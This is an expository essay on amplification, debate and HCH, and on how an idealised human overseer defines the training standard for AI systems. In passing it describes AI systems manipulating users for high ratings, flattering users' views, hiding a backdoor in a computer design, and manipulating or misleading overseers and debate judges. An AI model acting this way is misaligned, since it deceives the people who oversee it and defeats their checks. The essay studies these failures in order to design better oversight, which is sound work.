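# The idealised human overseer as the standard for machine beliefs in amplification and debate

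## Why amplification and debate need a human standard

Iterated amplification and debate are two proposals for training AI systems to do work that people cannot check directly. Researchers at OpenAI put forward both in 2018. Each proposal takes its training signal from human judgement and uses AI systems to improve that judgement. An overseer is whatever evaluates a machine's outputs and supplies its training signal, either a person or a person with machine help. The base human is the actual person whose judgements go into the procedure. Both proposals also rely on the idea of an idealised overseer, who is the base human with more time, more knowledge or fewer faults. This hypothetical overseer defines good judgement, and the real training procedure has to match it as closely as it can.

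### Where human approval stops working

A machine-learning system learns from labels, scores or rewards that mark some outputs as better than others. A program can supply these for some tasks, such as playing Go, where the rules determine who won, but for many others people supply them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training chatbots, people compare a model's responses and a second model learns to predict their preferences. The first model is then trained to produce responses that the second scores highly. This depends on people being able to tell a good response from a bad one.

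Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe tasks that a single person cannot do, such as setting economic policy, advancing the frontier of science and managing the security of a large computer network. A person also cannot take in enough of what a system observes to judge how well it does these tasks. Developers could in principle wait for results, such as several years of economic growth, but a system learns very slowly from feedback that arrives after years. They therefore tend to fall back on a proxy such as user-reported satisfaction, which is easy to measure and usually goes along with long-term benefit to society. However, a system that trains hard enough on satisfaction may learn to keep up false appearances or to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

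Milder versions of the problem already occur. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, describes reward models that favour longer answers over better ones. It also cites a test in which a model's verdict on an argument agreed with the user's stated view 80% of the time. A careful rater can learn to watch for length and flattery, but there is a harder case in which care does not help.

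Suppose a company asks an AI system to design a computer, and an engineer reviews the result. The design meets the specification, passes every test the engineer can think of and has clear documentation. It may also contain a backdoor, a hidden way for an attacker to take over the machine. If it does, the AI system knows about the backdoor and the engineer does not. The engineer approves the design either way, so a training process that rewards approval gives the clean design and the compromised one the same score. If the backdoor also makes the design a little cheaper, the compromised one scores higher. (The example is adapted from one Paul Christiano gives in the discussion under his 2019 post *Towards formalizing universality*.)

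### Two ways of helping the judge

Amplification makes a person a better judge by letting them split a question and give the parts to machine assistants. An engineer who cannot answer "is this design safe?" might ask one assistant which components can write to memory, ask another whether the network controller accepts undocumented commands, and then combine the replies. In the next step, distillation, developers train one fast model to reproduce what the person and the assistants produce together. That model becomes the new assistant, and the process repeats. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to mean a human answering a question with access to a model M. In the simplest form of the scheme, developers repeatedly train M to imitate Amp(M). At first M answers at random, so the person works without useful help. M learns to copy the person's simplest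 answers, the person uses those to answer slightly harder questions, and M then learns these answers too. At every stage the person with assistants is modestly better than M alone, so M still has something to learn. To save human time, Christiano and colleagues also train a separate model to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, and use it to generate the training data. If all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the person, though it need not follow the steps such a team would take.

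*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game between two AI systems. Both see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides who won, with one side's gain being the other's loss. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first debater points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have settled on the wrong answer after any of the earlier statements, but doesn't have to hear every consideration, because strong debaters pick out the one line of argument that decides the question. The scheme assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In the case of the computer,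 a debater who calls the design sound should lose to one who can point to the few lines of circuitry that let an attacker in. After training, the developers can skip the debate and use the model's opening answer.

Amplification and debate both break a judgement the engineer cannot make into smaller ones they may be able to make. In amplification, independent copies of the assistant answer the subquestions, while in debate, systems with a stake in the outcome answer them.

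### Why truth cannot be the signal

The engineer's opinion matters even though the design either has a backdoor or does not. To reward the system for telling the truth about the design, the training process needs a score for each output, and someone or something has to work out that score. If a program could find every backdoor, the company would run it and need neither scheme. If the company waited to see whether an attacker took over the computer, the score would come after the damage, and a design with a backdoor that nobody had used yet would pass as clean.

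Irving and colleagues suggest, for example, that the judge of a debate might be told that the winner is the agent who "said the most useful true thing". Although the instruction refers to truth, the debaters learn from the judge's verdict about it. In a small experiment with images of digits, Irving and colleagues fixed the judge before the debaters played. Training the judge and debaters together would have required knowing the right answer during the game, and debate is meant to work without that knowledge.

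Amplification has the same gap. It closely resembles the method behind AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself Go and chess. In AlphaZero, a slow search finds better moves than the network would, and the network then learns to produce those moves directly. The rules of the game determine which positions are wins. Christiano and colleagues remove that external objective. They hold that a "good" answer is defined only implicitly, by how the person combines the subanswers, which usually takes value judgements as well as facts. This seems right even for something as technical as the computer. Customers may disagree about whether a port that lets the manufacturer repair machines remotely is a convenience or a backdoor, and inspecting the circuit can't settle how much risk is acceptable.

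So human judgement has to stand in for the truth, and it has to be improved first, because unaided judgement has already failed. Any flaws that survive the improvement become part of the standard.

Rival approaches do not obviously avoid this problem. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer what people want from how they behave. Christiano and colleagues object that, for tasks beyond human ability, it would need to predict what people *would* prefer without their cognitive limits, and that nobody observes the ground truth about human preferences needed to check such a prediction. That approach, too, relies on an idealised human, whom it has to infer from ordinary behaviour, whereas amplification has real people work under better conditions and uses what they produce. Whether what they produce is right is no easier to observe. Shah and colleagues mention another route, weak-to-strong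 generalisation, which accepts a flawed training signal and adjusts the training so that the model still generalises well. They caution that nobody has a good theory of when it will.

### DeepMind's statement of the target

Shah and colleagues give the clearest recent account of what the improved judgement should be. They group debate, iterated amplification and several related methods under the name amplified oversight. In their account, these methods all aim to make a person's feedback on a single input and output as good as it would be if that person "understood all of the reasons that the AI system produced that output" and "had unlimited ability to reflect on the correct decision".

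Shah and colleagues use "reasons" broadly, to include any factor that the AI system could in principle predict, which means the factor must be present somewhere in the system or its training. The system need not be able to put the factor into words. It counts if researchers could train a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations) to detect it. They compare such factors to unconscious biases, which affect what a person does even though the person can't report them. On this reading, the engineer in the ideal case knows about the backdoor whenever the AI system has information about it, even if the system would never have mentioned it.

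The definition also deliberately leaves out problems that the AI system itself doesn't know about. If the computer failed because of a physical effect in the chip that nothing in the system represents, the perfectly informed engineer would have approved the design too, and by this standard the approval would be good feedback. Shah and colleagues class such cases as mistakes and leave them to other remedies, such as testing and staged deployment. The idealised overseer therefore only has to know what the machine knows, which is a lower standard than being right about the world, and perhaps a reachable one.

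The standard requires unlimited reflection because knowing about a feature does not settle how to judge it. An engineer who learns of the remote-repair port still has to work out who could abuse it and whether the customer would mind. Shah and colleagues start from a stronger principle, informed oversight, under which the overseer knows everything the AI system knew and always *correctly* endorses its outputs. The version with reflection sounds more modest, but it still refers to "the correct decision" without defining one. Anyone who doubts that enough reflection leads all sensible people to the same conclusion will want to know whose reflection is meant and where it starts.

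### Different ways to improve a person

The human overseer can be idealised in several ways. One is to give the person more time, or more copies of themselves to work with. The purest version of this is HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), in which a person can consult a copy of themselves, who can consult another copy, and so on. Another way is to give the person information they lack, especially about what is happening inside the machine. For this purpose, in his post, Christiano considers debaters who share weights and activations with the system under examination throughout its training. A third way is to try to remove the person's errors. Irving and colleagues worry that people judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion, so they suggest taking majority votes among several judges, giving better judges more weight, and teaching judges. Shah and colleagues suggest, more ambitiously,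 that it may be possible to learn a model of human biases and correct for them.

One kind of improvement does not make up for the lack of another. An engineer with a century to spare but no view of the AI system's internals may never think to look at the right component. The same engineer, given a complete account of the system's reasons but only fifteen minutes to read it, may miss the backdoor hundreds of pages in. And a thousand engineers who all learned to overlook the same kind of attack will all approve the design, because a majority vote helps only with errors that differ from judge to judge.

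The improvements can even work against each other. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a 2018 forum post, contrasts two overseers that readers of Christiano's work often confuse. The high-bandwidth overseer is a person who has between fifteen minutes and a day to look at as much of the material as they can. The danger is that an input, such as a misleading philosophical argument or blackmail, corrupts one copy of the person, who then passes it on to the others. The low-bandwidth overseer sees only items from a fixed set of possible inputs, small enough for others to check how the person behaves on them. Christiano has speculated that a set of 10⁸ inputs would probably be safe and one of 10³⁰ probably unsafe, which the post translates into a range from roughly 10 to 38 words of ordinary English. A person who sees ten words at a time is hard to corrupt, but they can't use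 any knowledge that depends on seeing the whole problem, and the post notes that a lookup table could replace them. An experienced engineer, for example, couldn't sense that something was off about the layout of a board, because they would never see the board. Two people who both defend the idealised human overseer may therefore have quite different overseers in mind.

### A definition and a procedure

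Every version so far mixes a standard that defines a good answer with a procedure that somebody can run, and the two are better kept apart. In amplification, the standard is what the person would conclude if splitting and delegating went on as far as it usefully could. The procedure is a finite number of training rounds with an imperfect model. In debate, the standard is the verdict the judge reaches when both sides argue as well as possible, and the procedure has two trained networks argue as well as they have learned to. Some of the later theory tries to narrow the gap between standard and procedure. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) notes that the original framework assumed an honest debater able to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, which soon exceeds what any real computer can do. It designs debates in which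 a polynomial number, which grows far more slowly, is enough.

A commenter under the 2018 forum post calls the two parts the "target" and "hitting the target", and offers evolution as a warning. Reproductive fitness was a clear target, but selecting for it produced human beings, who want many other things. Similarly, the AI system with the backdoor could come out of a training run whose standard was faultless. It is just as possible for a model to learn faithfully to satisfy an overseer who was never good enough. Christiano does not expect any practical version of these schemes to be well enough informed unless the idealised version is, which is a reason to examine the ideal first. He also thinks that even a sound ideal would need further ideas before it became a working system.

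Three questions about this standard are unsettled. What exactly is it, once someone specifies the copies, the time and the information? How could anyone compare a machine's beliefs with it, when the machine may hold those beliefs in a form no person has seen? And where nobody can check the answer, is there a definite fact about what the idealised engineer would conclude, or does the conclusion depend on how one chooses to improve the engineer?

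## A human who can consult copies of themselves

HCH defines an idealised overseer as a person who can consult as many copies of themselves as they like. It doesn't correct the person's beliefs or make them cleverer. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, a post first published in January 2016, Paul Christiano (2018) calls it the best way he knows to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", though he says it has plenty of problems.

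### The definition step by step

Christiano calls the person Hugh and gives him a question-answering machine. Hugh works on a question for a while, asks the machine questions of his own if he wants to, and then answers. The machine answers each of Hugh's questions exactly as Hugh would if he were asked it and had the same machine to help. Consulting the machine therefore amounts to consulting a copy of Hugh, and the definition doesn't limit how long the chain of copies can grow.

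Suppose the engineer reviewing the computer design takes Hugh's place and asks, as before, which components can write to memory. A copy of the engineer receives the question, perhaps with a diagram, without knowing why it was asked. The copy might ask further copies about each component separately, and they might answer by looking at a few lines of circuitry. The answers then pass back up until the first engineer has enough information to give a verdict.

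Rafael Harth, a commenter under the post, points out that HCH is a family of standards, because someone has to choose the person and decide how long each copy may think. Copies of one engineer with an hour each may reach a different verdict from copies of another with a day each. Harth also explains that nobody could run the scheme literally, because no copies of people exist and each person's clock would have to stop while they waited for a reply. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* notes that if the clock kept running, the whole tree of copies would have to finish in the time allowed to the person at the top. Ought was set up to study whether people can do difficult thinking by splitting it into small parts. Its taxonomy starts with a single worker who has 15 minutes for a task, then lets that worker call on further workers up to some limit, and HCH is the case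 with no limit.

In the basic version, a copy answers one question and disappears. Strong HCH, which Christiano describes in a separate post, allows more conversation. Ought credits that post with introducing internal dialogue, in which Hugh can send a follow-up message to a copy that still remembers their earlier exchange. He can also give one copy a pointer to another so that the two can talk. A pointer is a label that stands for something else, and people can pass it on without opening it. Ought treats every reply as creating a new version of the copy while keeping the old one, so Hugh could go back and ask the earlier version something different. A real person can't be returned to an earlier state, so Ought suggests giving the written record to a new worker instead. Pointers to data let a person direct others to sort a list of a million items, even though no one could read the list in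 15 minutes. When later writers mention HCH, they usually mean the strong version.

### Versions that someone could build

Christiano also defines three variants of HCH that replace the perfect imitation with a real system. If P is a prediction algorithm, HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. If A is a reinforcement learning algorithm, max-HCHᴬ is A's output when its objective is to maximise the score given by a human who can consult max-HCHᴬ. In HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ, the participants in a market bet on what a human will say after consulting that same market.

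Training is possible in each of these cases because the person consults the imperfect system. Developers can have a real engineer use the current system and record what the engineer says or how they score an output. Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, another version of the post, contrasts max-HCHᴬ with a system trained to maximise the score that HCH itself would give. The latter seems much more likely to choose good actions, but developers can't train it because they can't get scores from HCH. HCHᴾ likewise differs from P's prediction of HCH. Predicting HCH directly would probably bring P closer to the ideal, but HCHᴾ is easier to implement.

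None of the three can be more capable than the predictor, learner or market it uses. Christiano suspects that max-HCHᴬ can match its learner and that the other two probably fall short. He is unsure whether they would keep reflecting the person's judgement. An engineer who refuses to act on any answer they don't fully understand makes the system less capable but more likely to serve their interests. Christiano leaves open whether a prudent person can avoid this trade-off.

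Replacing perfect imitation with something weaker may also be riskier than it appears. *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (Yudkowsky, 2018), which includes Christiano's replies, gives the example of a program that solves a Rubik's Cube but, like the computer with a backdoor, may also do something its users never think to test for, such as using the machine's memory to send mobile-phone signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy programmer would write only what the programmer would write, so the problem would not arise. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks exact imitation is harder than outperforming the person. For example, it is harder to play Go so much like the master Shuusaku that a scholar could not tell the difference than it is to beat him. He argues that a machine able to imitate people that well would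 already be dangerously powerful, and that one that merely fools an observer gives no protection against flaws the observer can't see.

Christiano agrees that perfect imitation is implausible. His plan relies on a smarter overseer who can inspect the weaker system's workings, and on methods for finding situations where a system would behave badly. HCHᴾ therefore can't be assumed safe just because HCH would be.

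### When the definition leaves the answer open

The definition is circular, since Hugh's answers depend on the machine's and the machine's answers depend on Hugh's. Write H(q, f) for the answer Hugh gives to question q when his machine answers according to some rule f. HCH is then a rule f for which

f(q) = H(q, f) for every question q.

A rule like this is called a fixed point, and there may be more than one. Suppose Hugh passes every question to the machine unchanged and repeats its reply. Then H(q, f) is f(q), the equation becomes f(q) = f(q), and every rule satisfies it. A machine that calls every computer design safe fits the definition as well as one that calls them all dangerous. There may also be no fixed point. If Hugh passes the machine a yes-or-no question and then gives the opposite of its answer, neither "yes" nor "no" satisfies the equation.

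A commenter called cousin_it worried about odder cases that don't depend on Hugh being lazy or contrary. HCH might return a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Each copy would give it because the copy below did, so the rule would be consistent even though nobody had thought about the question. Or HCH might be irrationally convinced that God exists and that the proof can't be communicated. cousin_it asked whether a practical approximation would end up at the right fixed point.

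Christiano conceded that unless each chain of questions ends, even a full description of Hugh allows a class of solutions. He said that if some of them are bad, somebody has to rule them out, and that he would not count on a method to find the good one by itself.

Richard Kennaway, another commenter, suggested that Hugh should only ask the machine about questions "smaller" than the one in front of him, and do the remaining work himself. This repairs the definition if no chain of questions can keep getting smaller for ever. Hugh answers the smallest questions without help, which determines the machine's answers to them. Those answers determine Hugh's answers to questions of the next size up, and so on, so only one rule f satisfies the definition. But it is hard to define what makes one question smaller than another. A mathematician may split a theorem into lemmas and find that one of the lemmas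 is harder than the theorem looked.

A budget ensures that every chain of questions stops, without any need to compare the questions. In Ought's taxonomy, each person has a limited number of calls and decides how many of them a subquestion may use. The person answering it reports how many they used, and the rest go back to whoever asked. However, the answer may depend on the size of the budget. If the Hugh who always contradicts the machine can pass the question down only a limited number of times, each extra level reverses the answer at the top. When the last copy in the chain says "yes", the copy above says "no", and the one above that says "yes". A more sensible person's answers might stop changing as the budget grows, but the definition doesn't guarantee this.

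If the chain of copies ends, every answer must originate with some copy in the tree. The last copy receives nothing from below, so brainwashing text can appear only if one of the copies writes it. But a persuasive mistake by one copy can still spread upwards, and a larger tree has more copies who might make one.

Kennaway doubted that his repair achieved much. If Hugh only asks smaller questions, he argued, HCH gives the answer Hugh would have reached alone, but faster. This assumes that Hugh could live long enough and keep the whole problem in his head, or at least in his notes.

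### A billion days of thought

To find out what HCH could do with limited resources, cousin_it proposed a tree with ten levels in which each person has one day to think and can put ten questions to the level below. If the person at the top counts as level one, the number of people is

1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111.

That is also the number of person-days, about three million years of work in total, although nobody works for longer than a day. Nine-tenths of the people are on the bottom level and can't consult anyone.

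Christiano was asked what the hardest problem such a tree could solve was. He said that it depended on the person, but guessed that it was "in the ballpark" of going from no calculus to general relativity, assuming that people could pass pointers. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that a day isn't long enough to become fluent in calculus, let alone use it. He asked Christiano to describe a typical day for people at different levels of the tree, but the thread contains no answer.

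Such a description would show whether three million years of labour can accumulate. Someone near the top has to ask for the right mathematics before knowing that it exists, and then recognise a good reply. Copies at the lower levels could write a good textbook, but it would be useless to a person who needed a month to read it. They might instead break each proof into steps and have other copies check them, so that the person at the top only has to see how the main results fit together. It is unclear whether someone who can't follow any of the proofs could do this.

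Ought observes that a larger number of calls also makes it more likely that some call fails, and that one person's wrong reply can spoil the final answer if those who use it aren't careful. If one person in a million made a bad mistake, cousin_it's tree would contain about 1,100 such people. The copies would need to become more reliable as a group as well as more capable, and Ought leaves open exactly how.

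### Whether many short thoughts add up to a long one

HCH grew out of an attempt to describe long reflection. In an earlier post, Christiano defined his considered judgement on a question as what he would say after working for a few days with his normal tools, such as programming, experiments and conversation, and an oracle. The oracle would immediately return his considered judgement on any other question he asked. He hoped that copies of a person who each think briefly could together stand in for one person who thinks for a very long time.

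Defenders of this hope sometimes use the example of choosing where to buy a house. There may be hundreds of suitable cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods, and each neighbourhood has dozens of features such as safety, price and things to do nearby. A buyer with unlimited time could visit them all. A buyer with many copies could instead send one to check each feature of each neighbourhood, have others combine the reports on each neighbourhood, and have still others compare neighbourhoods in pairs until one was left. The defenders think it would be enough if a large team of non-experts could together do what an expert does, even if HCH didn't always match a long-lived thinker step for step. The long-lived thinker is also not an entirely clear standard, since nobody knows what a person would be like after ten thousand years of thought, or whether they would still care about the same things.

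House-hunting is easy to divide into smaller questions, but some skills that seem indivisible may be divisible too. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* quotes Christiano on a game he had played three times, in which two debaters argue about what a picture shows. One debater says that it shows a cat because it has pointy ears. To defend this, the debater says that two lines meeting at 60 degrees separate an ear from the background, then makes simpler and simpler claims until the disagreement is about one pixel, which the judge may look at. Christiano believed that the honest debater could win quite easily, and took this as a strong sign that a tree of small questions could classify images. People don't recognise cats this way, so the example suggests that a tree can sometimes reach the same conclusion as a person by a completely different method.

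Ought points out that short consultations can in theory carry out any computation if the people involved can pass pointers, because each person can perform one step of a Turing machine, a simple general model of a computer. If some program could discover general relativity, the people in a large enough tree of consultations could run it by hand without needing to understand relativity or the program. Their judgement would contribute nothing to the result beyond their willingness to follow the rules.

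Yudkowsky thinks that any tree clever enough to be useful would end up like this. He calls it a Chinese Room Bureaucracy, after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which an English speaker in a room follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols and produces good answers without understanding a word. Because the person doesn't understand the symbols, Yudkowsky says, they also can't express their own taste when the room orders food. A tree of kind and honest people won't necessarily produce kind and honest results if none of them can see what the whole tree is doing.

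Yudkowsky's test case is Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses second derivatives. He chose it because no everyday metaphor explains it well enough for an engineer to use. If each person starts the day knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening, he doesn't see how any number of them could invent the method, unless they carried out a thinking machine's computations by hand. In that case, they couldn't tell whether the machine was using the method for good or ill. A very large tree of people might also act as a search for whatever output wins its members' approval, and he would expect such a search to find ways of manipulating them.

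Yudkowsky also worries that amplification, unlike DeepMind's Go programs, has no outside rule to decide who has won. Without such a rule, a Go network could run for longer without improving, because it would have only its own evaluations to go by. Similarly, HCH can be no wiser than the conclusions its people reach when left to themselves. He believes a civilisation of long-lived Paul Christianos "could do nice things", but he is not sure that people with an IQ of 90, living for one day each, would ever invent the wheel.

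Christiano agrees that amplification does no better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he expects people to converge eventually on good enough answers, even if each has only a short time. He also agrees that well-meaning agents can together carry out a harmful process. But he thinks the harm comes from specific optimisation pressures, not simply from the fact that nobody sees the whole process. The task, in his view, is to make the tree more capable without introducing those pressures.

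Ought's taxonomy suggests one way to let the people in the tree see more. A person could retrieve the entire tree of questions and answers as an object and ask other copies to look for faults that no one could have noticed from their own part of it. Ought also explains that this may not work, because examining a huge computation in small pieces is itself a hard problem. If short thoughts could solve it, they could probably fix the tree's other failings too, so the tree may already need the ability that this inspection is meant to provide.

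Christiano traced the dispute to a disagreement about how far thinking can be divided. He proposed that he and Yudkowsky look for simple tasks on which they would predict different results, and then test their predictions.

### Ought's experiments

Ought was already preparing experiments on this question, but the early ones were small. Ought's *2018 07 16 progress update* (2018) mentions only informal trials with one person using Mosaic, a web app for answering questions by splitting them into further questions. Someone who splits a question and then answers the parts remembers what each part is for, whereas a copy in HCH does not. Ought therefore planned to run a version with about five people in the following two months, to see how much harder real isolation made the work. Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018) describes a second app, Relay, which did not impose a question-and-answer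 structure because Ought wanted to see how people would choose to divide the work.

From September to November 2018, Ought had people solve programming problems in relay. Each player worked for ten minutes and then handed their notes and code to a new player who had seen none of the earlier work. The players solved some of the problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One player recalled being handed a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried, gave no clear next step, and sometimes took the full ten minutes to read. Players made progress more easily when somebody had left them a self-contained task. In a problem about prime numbers, for example, a player could write a fast test for whether a number is prime without understanding the rest of the problem.

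Rohin Shah, first author of Google DeepMind's safety strategy, had predicted much of this before anyone played. He considered a puzzle asking for the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged to make exactly five cubes. Its proposer was 75% confident of solving it alone in five hours. Shah expected the relay to take more than fifty times as long, or over 250 hours of work and 1,500 players. He suspected that the team would never finish unless one player could solve the puzzle alone in ten minutes, though he admitted that he might be underestimating the strategies people would invent. A participant later said that some problems were solved only after one player, usually the same one, ignored the mostly useless shared notes and worked out the whole answer.

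That kind of solution is poor evidence for HCH. In a relay between different people, one strong player can make up for weaker teammates, but the people in HCH are all copies of the same person. If the engineer can't solve a problem alone in the time allowed, neither can any of the copies.

The relay's difficulties don't count heavily against HCH either. The players formed a line, each leaving notes for the next, whereas HCH branches and the person who asks a question gets the answer back. The players also didn't know one another's habits, while Hugh could decide in advance how his copies should write things down. Someone who helped run the project said afterwards that it revealed little about the larger question, because the choice of problems, the teams or the software might have caused the difficulties. A fiftyfold loss of efficiency could make a trained system uneconomic, but it matters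 much less for HCH, which is a definition and can include as many people as it needs.

### The comparison with real organisations

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought Ought's result was predictable from ordinary working life. In 2022 he described HCH as an infinite bureaucracy, in what he called an uncharitable rant that did not represent his considered view. Supporters of HCH tend to say that its members, unlike real officials, all want to help. Wentworth answers that most real officials want to help too, and that their organisations fail because coordinating people is difficult and problems rarely divide cleanly.

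Wentworth gives the example of a business owner and a lawyer who draw up a contract. The owner knows what the business needs, the lawyer knows the law, and both have every reason to cooperate. Wentworth would still expect a better contract from an owner who was also an expert in contract law. People have been trying to solve this problem of combining different people's knowledge for centuries, with plenty of money at stake. An engineer who agreed with him described ten-person teams whose members constantly had to explain things to one another, because the best solution to a problem with a laser might be a change to an algorithm. The engineer thought that splitting the same work among a hundred people, each with a tenth of the time, would have wrecked the project. Wentworth accepts that some work can be divided, as on a production line, but argues that a scheme for supervising AI has to divide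 nearly every task it is given, and that a single part that is hard to divide may be enough to make the scheme fail.

Wei Dai doubted that the comparison with firms applies to copies of one person, because economic theories of why organisations are inefficient mostly assume that people have different interests. Wentworth replied that shared goals do not solve the problem of information. He had worked at start-ups of about twenty people who seemed basically to want the same thing, and they still had many coordination problems. He argued that prices are useful even among friends because they show what something costs somebody else.

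Shah also replied that training a human organisation to use an elaborate procedure takes more work with every person who joins, whereas a developer who uses one model throughout the tree only has to teach it once. He added that after a hundred rounds of amplification with two subquestions each, the tree would contain about 2¹⁰⁰ agents, far more than any bureaucracy in history, and might be able to use methods that no real organisation could. Wentworth accepted the argument about training and wanted people to test it. He rejected the argument from size because, as far as anyone can observe, bureaucracies get worse as they grow.

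He also worried about which messages would reach the top. Suppose a copy far down the tree ignores its question and reports that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive, the next copy may pass it on, whether or not it is true. An exponentially large tree would produce many such messages, and the ones that reached the top would be those that copies were most likely to pass on. This could happen even if every copy was honest and did its best, and Kennaway's rule about smaller questions would not prevent it.

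Wentworth expected that copies of himself placed in the tree would politely decline to take part. He was more hopeful about copies who could form small teams, talk at length and post questions on a forum, though he suspected that most people overrate how well a society of themselves would work. Strong HCH could imitate some of this, since its members can stay in contact and introduce one another. Copies of the same person might endorse a computer design in one arrangement and reject it in the other, so anyone who uses HCH as a standard has to choose how to organise the copies as well as whom to copy.

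## The human judge in debate's theorems

In HCH, copies of a person answer a tree of questions. Debate relies on a similar tree, but two AI systems choose a single path through it and one person judges only the end of that path. Researchers have proved several theorems about when this is enough to produce the right answer. Each theorem depends on a definition of the right answer, and in most of the recent ones that definition includes the person's own judgements.

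### One path out of a million

Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the prime numbers below some enormous number. A judge can test whether one number is prime but can't test them all. The first debater, Alice, states the total and the count for each half of the range. The judge checks that the two counts add up to the total. If they do but the total is wrong, at least one count must be wrong too, and the second debater, Bob, picks one to dispute. Alice divides that half in the same way, and they continue until a single number is left for the judge to test.

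The same game works for the engineer reviewing a computer. Suppose the design has 1,048,576 blocks of circuitry, and the question is how many of them can write to a protected part of memory. At each split, Bob says whether the mistake is in the first half. Twenty splits lead from the whole design to one block, because 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. The engineer checks 20 additions and inspects one block. Inspecting every block would take about 17,500 hours at a minute each.

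A single block is informative because Bob chose it and he wins by exposing a mistake. If Alice had miscounted by one, an engineer who chose a block at random would have less than one chance in a million of finding the mistake. If Alice's total and all her later counts are right, every block Bob can reach will match her count. If her total is wrong, Bob can trace the mistake to a single block whatever later counts she gives, provided he knows at every split which half contains it.

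To measure how far this goes, Irving and colleagues replace the person with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. H can solve simple problems alone. If an AI system proposes an answer x for H to check, H can settle any question of the form "is there an x that H accepts?". With an opponent who replies with y, the question becomes

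∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

or "is there an x that H accepts whatever the reply?". Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". When the number of turns can grow polynomially, best play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns belongs to this class.

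Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy, since they give the debaters unlimited computing power and don't expect real systems to solve all of PSPACE. The theorem also fits the judge to the problem, because it shows only that for each problem in PSPACE there is some algorithm H that makes the debate work. A company can't choose its engineer in this way, and nobody has written the engineer's judgement down as an algorithm.

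### The person as an oracle

In their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues bring the person back into the theory as an oracle 𝒪, which answers each question yes or no in one step without revealing how it reached the answer. A machine M follows a set of instructions and consults 𝒪 whenever it needs a judgement, and M^𝒪(x) is its output on problem x.

In the paper's example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. M is the researcher's plan, written in ordinary English: search for studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measure final exam results after at least six weeks, and then run the statistics. The oracle judges whether a study has a clear flaw. In this model, the correct answer is by definition whatever M would output if somebody carried out the whole plan and asked a person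 for every judgement it requires.

This standard is more definite than HCH because M stops after a limited number of steps, which avoids a circular definition with several solutions or none. But somebody has to supply the instructions, whereas people in HCH decide for themselves how to split a question and combine the replies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues loosen this requirement by letting an AI system propose and justify a plan. M then consists of instructions to check every step of the justification and carry out the plan.

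The theorems therefore guarantee agreement with a computation based on human judgements, which guarantees agreement with the world only if the plan is sound and the judgements are right. Suppose nearly everyone who reads one popular caffeine study overlooks the same statistical mistake. M keeps the study, and the "correct" answer relies on it. An honest debater has to keep it too, because honesty in this model means accurately predicting what people would judge. A debater who leaves the study out will lose when the judge asks people about it, unless the plan gives debaters a chance to explain the mistake.

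Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, also describe formal work on debate as treating human judgements as the definition of what is correct. In their own model, a statement is true or false whatever the person thinks, and a person questioning a single AI system may check its replies wrongly. Their proofs need a limit on how often such mistakes happen, and whoever applies the model has to supply that limit. The oracle model doesn't need one because the oracle is correct by definition.

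Treating the person as an oracle also explains why there are two debaters. Well-known theorems show that a single untrusted machine can prove the result of a huge computation to a weak verifier. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that these theorems fail when the computation consults an oracle. Adding a second machine with a reason to expose the first one's errors makes efficient checking possible again.

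### Doubly-efficient debate

Debate is called doubly efficient when an honest debater does little more work than it takes to solve the problem, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power, and the judge does far less work than either debater.

In the simplest version, the person always gives the same answer to the same question. Alice writes out every step of M's computation, Bob names a step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If it involves a human judgement, the judge asks the person. Bob can find a mistake because he can see the whole computation and is assumed to be able to predict human judgements. The number of questions that reach a real person stays constant however long the computation is.

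This version relies on cross-examination, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues introduced in *Writeup*, a 2020 report on debate research. The judge and the debaters may question separate copies of a debater that can't communicate with each other. This makes it harder for a dishonest debater to adjust one answer to fit another.

Real people disagree with one another and sometimes with themselves, so a second version works with probabilities. Each step goes as follows:

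1. Alice states how likely it is that a person would say yes, for example a probability of 3/4 that people would find a clear flaw in a certain study.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1. The protocol adds them and drops any whole number, so that neither debater can control the result.
3. If the result is no more than 3/4, the computation continues as if a person had said yes. Otherwise it continues as if they had said no.
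4. Bob accepts the step or stops the debate. If he stops it, the judge collects many human answers to that one question, and Alice loses if the share of yes answers is too far from 3/4.

If Bob never stops the debate, the judge accepts the final output. Alice wins with probability at least 3/5 when she is right and honest, and at most 2/5 when she is wrong and Bob is honest. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result widens this gap.

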